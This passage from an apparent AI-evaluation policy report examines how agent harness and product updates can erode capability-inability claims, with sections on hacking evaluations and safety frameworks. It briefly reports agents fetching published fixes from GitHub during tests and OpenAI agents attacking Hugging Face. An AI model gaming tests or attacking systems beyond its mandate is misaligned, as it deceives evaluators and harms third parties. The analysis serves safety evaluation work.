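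METR worried that Claude Code might need more tokens, so it repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens per attempt. The preliminary result barely changed. Another limit was that the code connecting the products to METR's test system was rough. METR thought small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might help moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though METR doubted it would more than double the horizon. METR also tested only one version of each product, and both models have since had several successors.

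METR's test had no human user, which is its most important limit as evidence that a model cannot do something. People usually check on these products while they run, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help when no user was there to respond. In the main hacking threat model that Goemans and colleagues describe, a non-expert works with the system. A product that explains its plan and asks sensible questions could help that person more than a bare loop would, and METR's test could not have detected this.

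### Coding scores compared with plain reruns

An agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks when a run is repeated, so part of any difference between two harnesses is luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how large that part is. They ran seven models in Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and doesn't manage its context. They then repeated many of the runs without changing anything. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, with tests that check whether the agent's repair works.

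On the 45 hardest tasks, two runs of the same model typically gave different results on about 13% of tasks, whether they used the same harness or different ones. Changing the model raised this to 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of these tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On about 445 other tasks, which four of the models attempted, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons, and Claude Code was on average only 0.2 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

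There were exceptions, and they favoured different harnesses. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. The likely cause is a cap on the length of a single response. When the model reached the cap, Claude Code prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

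Other researchers have reported bigger gaps, some of which may come from how the harness is connected to the test. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with minimal connecting code and 73.4% with the full version. METR therefore had good reason to worry about its rough wrappers.

Liu and Han also cut the agents off from the internet, because in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. Those attempts passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network, though the two groups' tasks may not have been equally hard. Looking up the answer spoils a test of programming skill, but an attacker can use a working exploit found online. A web tool could therefore add a good deal to what a model can do in real use, even where harnesses hardly differ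 offline.

### Successive releases of the same product

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a single harness changes, which a comparison of Claude Code with ReAct does not show. They tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each task twice per release. They ran the model on their own server so that nobody could alter it between releases.

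The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend, and one of the highest scores came from one of the earliest releases. Over the same period, average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.44, but the gains did not accumulate.

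Some of that movement is luck. Two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of tasks, and at that rate chance alone would spread the scores of 35 identical releases over roughly 10 points. The observed spread was 16 points, so some updates probably raised the score and others lowered it. Features built for long jobs had little chance to improve the score, because Ben Sghaier and colleagues stopped every attempt after ten minutes and used a fairly small model.

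Nobody seems to have published a release-by-release study of Claude Code or Codex. The closest is a single check by Liu and Han, who ran Claude Opus 5 in a Claude Code release from a year earlier. The old release scored within one task of the current one on the 45 hard tasks. It predates automatic memory, agent teams and all the other changes listed for Opus 4.6's ten weeks, so the result is evidence against a large cumulative gain on bug repair. It is not strong evidence against a moderate gain, because Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

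Added features can also interfere with one another. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) compares Claude Code equipped only for the current task with Claude Code equipped with everything it has accumulated from other tasks. Accumulated skills left the pass rate at 13.2% on one benchmark and raised it from 29.3% to 30.2% on another. Accumulated agents lowered it slightly on both, from 11.0% to 10.6% and from 16.9% to 15.3%.

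### Updates that made Claude Code worse

In April 2026, after weeks of user complaints, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three product changes and said the model's weights had not changed. In one of these changes, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. Most users kept the lower default.

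The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw the agent forget things and repeat itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

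The third was an instruction to be brief, using at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic had tried it internally for several weeks and seen no loss in its evaluations before shipping it on 16 April. When it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

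Users had noticed more problems than the company's tests had detected. InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, who found that the agent was doing less research before editing files. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm all her claims. Anthropic's staff had partly been using different builds from customers. The bug in the second change appeared only in sessions left idle, and an automated evaluation would seldom leave a session idle for an hour.

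If a company's routine tests can miss a 3% loss for weeks, they can miss a 3% gain too. Fixing a fault is also an update. If evaluators had tested the product while it had one of these faults, the fix would later have given every customer a better agent than the one in the test report.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games with no instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it uses fewer actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports how OpenAI's new model did on games that ARC Prize keeps private. The model's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

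The Standard harness is deliberately minimal so that models from different companies face the same conditions. From one move to the next, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The headline figures come from different effort settings (the highest for 62.7%, a lower one for 99.9%), but the gap is large at every setting:

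| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The better scores were also cheaper. At maximum effort, the run cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 without it.

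OpenAI had explained the problem in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own measurements with Astra show the same effect.

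They also suggest that retained reasoning explains only part of the gain. With effort at "none", the model should have little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter handles the conversation, probably accounts for much of that.

At release, Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with the Standard harness. Because both scores belong to the same model, the 37-point gap does not reflect progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also made, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%.

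OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex already used retained reasoning and compaction, so a product update didn't produce the gap either. An evaluator relying on the Standard harness would have underestimated the product from its first day. That failure of elicitation undermines claim (b), which covers every harness available at release. The result is still relevant to product updates because it shows how much performance depends on whether a harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 stopped a shipped product from keeping that reasoning until a fix restored the behavior.

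### Different tools and roles on research questions

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on it in three harnesses: ReAct, one with separate planner, worker and reviewer roles, and one in which the model writes a full plan before it acts. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role harness. These scores exclude attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface, and counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst harness was 6 points.

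Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. Anthropic's models followed that pattern on the easier questions once he removed the faulty attempts, but not on the harder ones, where the gap between harnesses was 26 points for Haiku, the weakest model, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. A developer therefore cannot assume that the harness will matter less as its models improve.

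The division of roles does not account for all 28 points. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. For Opus, those two had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct. The tools may have mattered more than the roles, though the planning that both harnesses share could also explain this result. With identical tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% when it planned first and 75% with the three roles. Planning first lowered Haiku's score to 23% on the easier questions.

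Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money. A model that reasons at length may already do some of the planning that these harnesses force on it, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use. The gaps are close to one he cites from 2025, when Pimpale and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62% with a lot.

### Larger token budgets

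Higher effort, longer outputs and unattended runs all let an agent use more tokens on a job. Evaluators usually cap token use, which can hide some of what the agent can do. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, with results from hacking tests that it and the company Irregular had run. Recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, and each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. AISI used compaction to make these long runs possible, and it could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the harness rather than the model.

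AISI widened the tests in July and reported in *More compute, more capability* that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering results by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. Tasks that would take a person longer also need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the strongest models succeeded 80% of the time at tasks about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and at tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million.

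METR found almost no change when it gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code. Its tasks were different from AISI's, and AISI notes that the pattern it found may not hold for all software engineering. METR also started from 8 million tokens, which may already have been enough for most of what Opus 4.5 could do.

Evaluators can anticipate gains from using more tokens better than most other gains, because they can pay for long runs before any product makes such runs easy. In AISI's March tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. If the score is still rising when evaluators reach the end of their budget, an update that lets customers run the agent overnight will probably raise what they can do with it.

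### Whether evaluators' harnesses already match the products

For self-contained coding tasks, the evidence supports fairly well the argument that product updates hardly matter because good evaluators already have harnesses as strong as the products. METR found no clear advantage for either product, Liu and Han found that a single command-line tool was usually enough, and a year of changes to Claude Code made no visible difference to Opus 5. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one run and its shell in another, Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal score both times.

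In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), Codex and Claude Code initially outscored a simple harness, mainly because they avoided common failures. For example, when a command in one task printed about 6 megabytes of text, Claude Code saved the text to a file, showed the model a short preview and went on to pass the task. After five rounds of automatic revision, the simple harness came within about 1.1 points of the products on average for three models. An evaluator can therefore catch up without a product team, but one who keeps using the first version of a harness will underestimate what the model can do.

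Some evaluators knowingly use set-ups that understate what a model can do. AISI acknowledged in May 2026 that its token cap and simple agent harness artificially limited its results on hacking tasks. This may be reasonable, because a fixed set-up makes models comparable over time, which is why ARC Prize kept its Standard harness. But a harness chosen to compare models fairly may be poorly suited to showing that a model cannot do something.

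No evidence supports the argument for several of the features that customers gained in 2026. Liu and Han gave each attempt a fresh configuration, so no agent could use notes from earlier work. None of these comparisons tested screen control, a team of agents working for days, or a person and an agent working together over weeks. Nobody knows whether evaluators' harnesses match the products on such work.

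### What predicts a large gain

The best way to estimate how much a better harness could add is to look at the failed attempts in the old test. If an attempt failed because the harness cut off a response or overflowed the context window, it might have succeeded in a better harness. The share of attempts lost to one of these faults is a rough upper limit on what fixing it can add. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode lost 34 of about 445 attempts (just under 8%) to its output cap, and it scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses. But the actual gain can be far below the limit. With the same model, mini-SWE-agent overflowed its context window in 11 of 45 hard tasks and still scored about as well as the other harnesses, because they failed most of those 11 tasks too.

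Better context management helps more on long jobs in which each step depends on earlier ones than on short repairs. The puzzle games are an extreme case, because a player who forgets the rules has to rediscover them. The size of the context window also matters. Liu and Han cite a result by Lewis in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when the window held only 20,000 tokens.

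Giving a model something new, such as web access or a specialised program, can help more than refining a tool it already has. When Astra could run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The model also has to be good enough to use what the harness provides and still have room to improve. In Liu and Han's first round of runs, no combination solved eight of the 45 hard tasks. Opus 5.5 already scored 95% on the larger set, so no harness can add much there.

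Product updates probably affect hacking scores more than scores for designing biological weapons. A hacking job can be long, its steps build on one another, and the agent can see immediately whether an attempt has worked. An agent designing a novel pathogen gets no such feedback until someone tests the plan in a laboratory, so more tokens and longer runs should help less. Better tools could still help, since Anthropic attributed some of the teams' difficulties in its CB-2 exercise to the product and its tools.

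## When an update is large enough to undo the claim

According to premise 4, the old tests stop supporting an inability claim once a product update may have raised performance on the relevant tasks. Almost any update could conceivably have done so, and if that were enough, even a new progress bar would leave a system card's inability claims unsupported. A developer therefore needs to know how much performance could improve before the old result stopped supporting the claim, and how much the updates since then could plausibly have raised performance.

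### Margin and material change

The margin is the distance between measured performance and the level that would undo the claim. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe, requires a large margin for any cautious inability argument, because testers will probably not find the best scaffolding for each task. Its example is GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even in that case, it is hard to rule out that later scaffolding will make the system dangerous, so the argument depends on how far the model is from danger. The framework therefore calls for developers to measure dangerous abilities on a continuous scale, using component skills and easier versions of the final task. A pass/fail result doesn't show whether a model that failed to carry out a full cyberattack failed at the first step or the last.

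Percentage points are a poor unit for the margin, because a five-point gain is a much larger improvement at 2% than at 50%. METR (2024) measures it in hours of skilled human work in an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities. Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain, as do Eli and Joel in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. Odds are convenient for a set of pass-or-fail tasks. They are the number of tasks solved divided by the number not solved, so a score of 20% has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

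Let *T* be the share of tasks at which the claim fails, as before, and let *u* be the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the evaluators' best score at release. The margin is then

*M* = [*T* / (1 − *T*)] ÷ [*u* / (1 − *u*)]

If *M* is 2, the odds of solving a task would have to double before the claim failed. *G* is the largest factor by which the changes since the release tests, taken together, could plausibly have multiplied those odds for the kind of user and attack the claim covers. The changes are material when *G* is at least *M*.

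The upper end of the interval comes from METR's protocol. If a safety case needs 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the interval includes that threshold, the developer should either run the tasks again, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. METR also adjusts the measured score for elicitation that others might add in later months. *G* represents that adjustment here.

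Under this definition, a developer can make a change immaterial by testing it. If a run shows that a new memory system adds almost nothing, *G* falls even though the system remains in the product. An update's size alone also doesn't determine whether it is material. The same subagent feature could be immaterial for a model that solves 1% of the tasks and material for one that solves 15%.

### A claim can stay true and lose its support

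After a material change, the claim is unsupported until someone reruns the tests, even if the capability gain turns out to be small. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes earlier findings as "incomplete" once a deployed system acquires new tools. "Incomplete" is more accurate than "wrong" because the findings still hold for the system the evaluators tested.

The evidence can also change while the product stays the same. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Project Naptime then ran the same model with a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. The model had the ability all along, but an inability claim based on the 5% might have looked sound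 until Project Naptime's results were published.

A model needs testing if a claim about its capabilities is unsupported, and safeguards or withdrawal if the claim is false. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes a rule for false claims from the first version of the policy. If a deployed model turned out to be under-elicited and could pass the evaluations, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw the model altogether, "given the safety buffer". The buffer came from setting the pass mark below the level of real danger, so that a model could pass before it could do the harm.

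### Twelve small updates

Suppose a model solves 8 of 100 proxy tasks at release, and the claim fails if its score reaches 20%. The odds of success would have to rise from 0.087 to 0.25, a factor of 2.9. If each relevant product update multiplies the odds by 1.10, eleven updates bring the score to 19.9%, and the twelfth pushes it above 20%.

This assumes that 8% is the model's true rate. With 100 tasks, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 15%, which leaves a factor of only 1.4. This factor is the margin *M* defined above, and the fourth update uses it up.

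| Updates since release | Score if the true rate was 8% | Score if the true rate was 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 11.3% | 20.5% |
| 6 | 13.3% | 23.8% |
| 11 | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| 12 | 21.4% | 35.6% |

One update raises the result from 8% to only 8.7%, a change that a test of 100 tasks can't detect. An evaluator using a separate sample of tasks for each version would need more than 20,000 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer who compares each version with the one before will therefore accurately report "no significant change" twelve times in a row.

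Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that only require a new drug to be not much worse than an existing one. If each trial uses the latest approved drug as its standard, quality can decline a little every time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this decline in diagnostic software. Each version their imaginary manufacturer proposed was slightly worse on one of two accuracy measures and better by half as much on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. An approval rule that compared each version only with the last approved one let the software become significantly worse on both measures. Rules that compared each version with every earlier approved one limited the decline.

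With an inability claim, the score on dangerous tasks drifts upwards, but the remedy is similar: the updated model has to be compared with the release baseline. By the tenth update, the invented model's expected score is about 18%, and a test of 100 tasks would detect the rise from 8% more often than not. Feng and colleagues found that comparing only with the first version worked badly when quality rose and then fell, because the software could lose its gains without failing the comparison. That isn't a drawback here, since a model that falls back to its release score is no more dangerous than it was at release.

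Comparing the new score with the threshold gives an earlier warning than comparing it with the old score. On 100 tasks, a score of 13 or more puts the 20% threshold inside the confidence interval, and the invented model would on average reach 13 at its sixth update. Under METR's rule, the developer would then have to test further or act as if the model had crossed the threshold. The evaluators should use fresh tasks, because if the original 100 suited the model badly, rerunning them would understate its ability again.

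Real updates vary in their effect instead of each raising the odds by 10%. By the earlier estimate, about 25 of the 60 Claude Code releases during Opus 4.6's ten weeks contained a relevant change. If each had multiplied the odds by 1.10, together they would have multiplied them by almost 11. Liu and Han's test of a year-old Claude Code release makes a gain of that size very unlikely for bug repair, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that scores in Qwen Code rose and fell without a trend. However, an attacker doesn't have to use the newest version. Liu and Han could still run the old release, and so could anyone who kept a copy. A claim about every harness during the model's time in use therefore depends on the best version so far.

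A single dangerous improvement can also go undetected. METR (2024) ran GPT-4 on 195 tasks in its own harness, which it improved in stages by adding tools, new prompts and a trained model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. If the gain was real, it multiplied the odds of success by 1.43. The same factor would raise the invented model from 15% to just over 20%.

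### Hard cases for the definition

OpenAI gave Codex an image generator in April 2026. This change is immaterial to a claim about exploiting software flaws, where *G* stays at about 1, but it might matter a good deal to a claim about tricking employees with forged documents. A developer therefore has to judge each update separately for every threat model, and can dismiss it only after checking where in the attack it could help. General benchmarks are a poor guide because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, an improvement that looks modest on one may become consequential in a particular setting.

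Some updates add features that customers could already have built, such as the scheduling in Claude Code's `/loop` command. Whether such an update is material depends on what the evaluators tried at release. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) recommends that scores reflect the abilities people could reach with plausible enhancements, not just those of the model as it is. If the evaluators met that standard, their baseline already includes a scheduler and the update adds nothing for a skilled attacker. If they tested only the product as shipped, the update exposes a gap in the evidence that was there from the start, so the developer can't blame the update for it.

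The same update can matter much more for non-experts. Suppose, in another invented case, that experts who write their own software for directing subagents solve 24 of 100 tasks with a model, while non-experts using the shipped product solve 8. The claim is that non-experts will solve fewer than 20 tasks with the model. An update then builds the experts' software into the product, and non-experts solve 22. The claim is now false, but a test that measured only the best achievable score would show no change, because that score is still 24.

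Several claims in use have been of this kind. The main hacking scenario in Goemans and colleagues involves a technical non-expert. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the threshold for weapons of mass destruction covered help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. For such claims, *G* has to measure the gain for the people specified in the threshold. Goemans and colleagues allow evaluators to make only a modest effort when the imagined attacker is a novice. This saves money at release, but the score stops being informative once the product does that work automatically for the novice. A claim lasts longer if evaluators elicit at an expert's level and require even that score to stay below the novices' pass mark. In the invented case, they would have measured a score of 24 at release and could not have made the claim.

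Two features that are each harmless alone can be dangerous together. Suppose 15 of the 100 tasks need both a practice copy of the target, for trying exploits, and enough time for hundreds of tries. Adding only the practice copy leaves the score at 8, because the agent runs out of time. Allowing only overnight runs also leaves it at 8, because the agent has no way to learn from its failures. With both, the model could solve up to 23. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, which makes this kind of interaction plausible.

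A developer who tested each feature separately would have cleared both. Testing every pair soon becomes impractical, since 25 features make 300 pairs, and a dangerous combination might involve three features. Testing the current product as a whole is more practical. But evaluators still need to choose which features to switch on, because accumulated features sometimes interfere with each other, as *EvoHarnessBench* found with agents.

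### Whether a wide margin is enough

If a model is far enough below a capability threshold, a developer might not need to examine updates one by one. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in October 2024, after its first year under its own policy. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it admitted that evaluators might have got "slightly better" performance in some tests with standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It maintained that the models were still far enough from the thresholds. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy wrote in an online discussion that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to bring them across.

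In terms of the definition, the employee was saying that *G* was large but *M* was larger. This argument is valid and can survive many product updates, but it requires an estimate of *G*. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for showing that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible enhancements, and described the future effects of enhancements as very difficult to estimate. It used six months of elapsed time to stand for accumulated improvements because the company had no way to measure them. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, most recently with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The problem was not limited to Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of 25% for its treatment of later enhancements, and called for the forecasts meant to show that the buffer was wide enough.

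Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think no such estimate can be trusted. In their view, an evaluation sets only a lower bound on ability, because a model that fails a task might still succeed with further training, a new scaffold or a new way of working with it. They also think evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's full ability. A model that narrowly fails at every component of an attack may look safe, but it might learn the missing pieces from material in its context.

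Barnett and Thiergart also object to safety buffers directly. A buffer assumes that weaker abilities that serve as a warning will appear well before dangerous ones, and they see no guarantee of that order. A better elicitation method could raise both at once. On this view, the small steps in the table above are misleading. The jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows multiplied the odds by about 47, and would have crossed a margin of 2.9 without any intermediate reading.

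A defender of wide margins can answer that a release decision doesn't require a strict upper bound, only that the model be unlikely to cross the threshold before the next test. Past gains are evidence of how likely that is. The size of later gains also depends on the starting point. In METR's experiment, OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 raised success from 5% to 30%, while METR's later work on the harness added only 8 points. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get once someone has competently trained a model to act as an agent. A jump like Project Naptime's may therefore mainly reflect a poor first test.

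That answer is reasonable but incomplete. METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Its tasks were not specifically dangerous, it had only limited access to the model's weights, and it left out several obvious techniques. Although GPT-6 Astra was a far more capable agent than GPT-4, its score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different harness. A developer could avoid that surprise by testing with the context management that its own products use, but it would be harder to anticipate a tool that does not exist yet.

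Barnett and Thiergart concede that if the danger is a human attacker, evaluators need to find only the abilities that attackers could find, which a sufficiently good team can do in principle. The team has to be better at this than the attackers, which may require that attackers lack some of its models and tools. For example, evaluators can train a copy of the model specifically for the dangerous task, which gives them an advantage as long as nobody steals the weights and does the same. Barnett and Thiergart do not extend this concession to a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

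Product updates make the condition about attackers harder to meet, because a novice who attacks a network a year after release has the model plus a year of a product team's work. The evaluators therefore have to outperform the future product as well as the novice. Their best advantage is the specially trained copy. If that copy scores far below the pass mark in a good harness, an update that only rearranges context or divides the work probably won't bring the model up to the mark. The trained copy is weaker evidence about an update that adds a new tool, because training can't show what the model would do with a program it never had.

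Wide margins were also easier to find in 2024. In its protocol that year, METR suggested that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. By July 2026, AISI was reporting that the strongest models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks of about 14 hours. The two measures differ, but the gap between one hour and 14 is large. *Safety Cases* had predicted that inability arguments would stop working as systems became more useful, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

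Anthropic's claim about automated research had almost no margin left by November 2026. The interval around the speed-up estimate that thezvi cites already includes the threshold of 2, so METR's rule would require more evidence or stronger precautions even before any product update.

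## What company frameworks and laws require after an update

METR's rule about confidence intervals is only a recommendation. A developer's obligations after a product update come from its own published policies and the law. These texts are mostly about models, so they clearly apply to new weights, but whether they apply to new software around old weights depends on each text's wording.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic rewrote its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The table compares version 2.2, from before the rewrite, with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

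| Text | Can a product update alone trigger a new assessment? | Who decides | What outsiders get to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Yes, if it adds significant features and a threshold is plausibly within reach | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Results and reasoning for "major deployments" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, for models under the EU AI Act, if integrations materially increase risk | OpenAI, with its Irish subsidiary responsible in the EU | System cards or similar reports when a model launches |
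| Anthropic, version 2.2 (no longer in force) | Only once six months of improvements had built up, or at an officer's discretion | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Key materials, without sensitive details |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No, but the next scheduled Risk Report covers the model again | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months |

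### New features under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless OpenAI already has safeguards in place for the risks at that level. Two of OpenAI's examples can involve unchanged weights. One is an agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do. The other is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as "significant new features", if the change makes the earlier report on the model's capabilities "no longer reasonably applicable". A new harness can therefore be enough to require new tests.

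OpenAI compares an updated model with the existing report, which is the right baseline for a claim that a model cannot do something. A series of small updates could together make that report inapplicable, even if each looks harmless compared with the previous version. But OpenAI describes the trigger as a single significant change and does not say that anyone must consider the combined effect of small ones.

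Whether a release requires a new report depends heavily on judgement. The Codex release of 16 April 2026 added screen control and long-running tasks, which most people would call significant new features. It would still not require a new report if OpenAI had already tested the model with similar tools and long runs, because the old report would then describe the new product reasonably well. Customers can't tell from the release notes whether OpenAI had done that testing.

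When it is unclear whether the framework covers a deployment, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides. The group also recommends what to do about the results, although the company's leadership can reject its advice and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions internally, and employees can ask for a summary, but it promises the public an account only of major deployments. If the group considers a new memory feature and concludes that the old report still applies, OpenAI doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell whether anyone considered the feature.

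If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold and then changes its weights by fine-tuning or compressing it, the framework ordinarily requires no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Someone has to identify that reason, and a company's routine tests can miss a change in performance for weeks, as the Claude Code episode of spring 2026 showed at Anthropic.

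Once a model has reached the Critical level, as GPT-6 Astra has for hacking, an update matters mainly if it gives attackers a way around the safeguards.

### Why OpenAI calls its own tests a lower bound

OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get from a model. Its evaluators use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". A low score under those conditions is good evidence for claim (b), which covers every harness available at release.

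OpenAI treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolding and elicitation keep improving. It repeats the point in the Frontier Governance Framework. This comes close to conceding the main argument of premise 4, since showing that a model can't do something requires an upper limit on its capabilities, and a lower bound only establishes the least it can do.

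OpenAI has to add an allowance for later improvement to get from one to the other. It says it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments and reassesses its evaluations "as needed" when elicitation techniques change. It accepts that *G*, the plausible gain since the tests, is greater than 1, but it publishes no estimate of *G* and no rule for when reassessment is needed.

It does describe one precaution that works without an estimate. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having reached it, even with no direct evidence. A later product update then cannot invalidate a claim that the model lacks the capability, because OpenAI no longer makes that claim. But the precaution helps only with models that look close to the threshold at release, and an allowance for future harnesses would matter for models that look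 comfortably below it.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI has said it will replace its Preparedness Framework. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company published an update about its safeguards on 18 August. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

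The safeguards OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face incident mainly concern what happens inside the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes isolated environments for risky workloads, training against deceptive behaviour, and monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Such measures may limit the damage from an ability the tests missed, but they don't establish when a product team should have its product retested.

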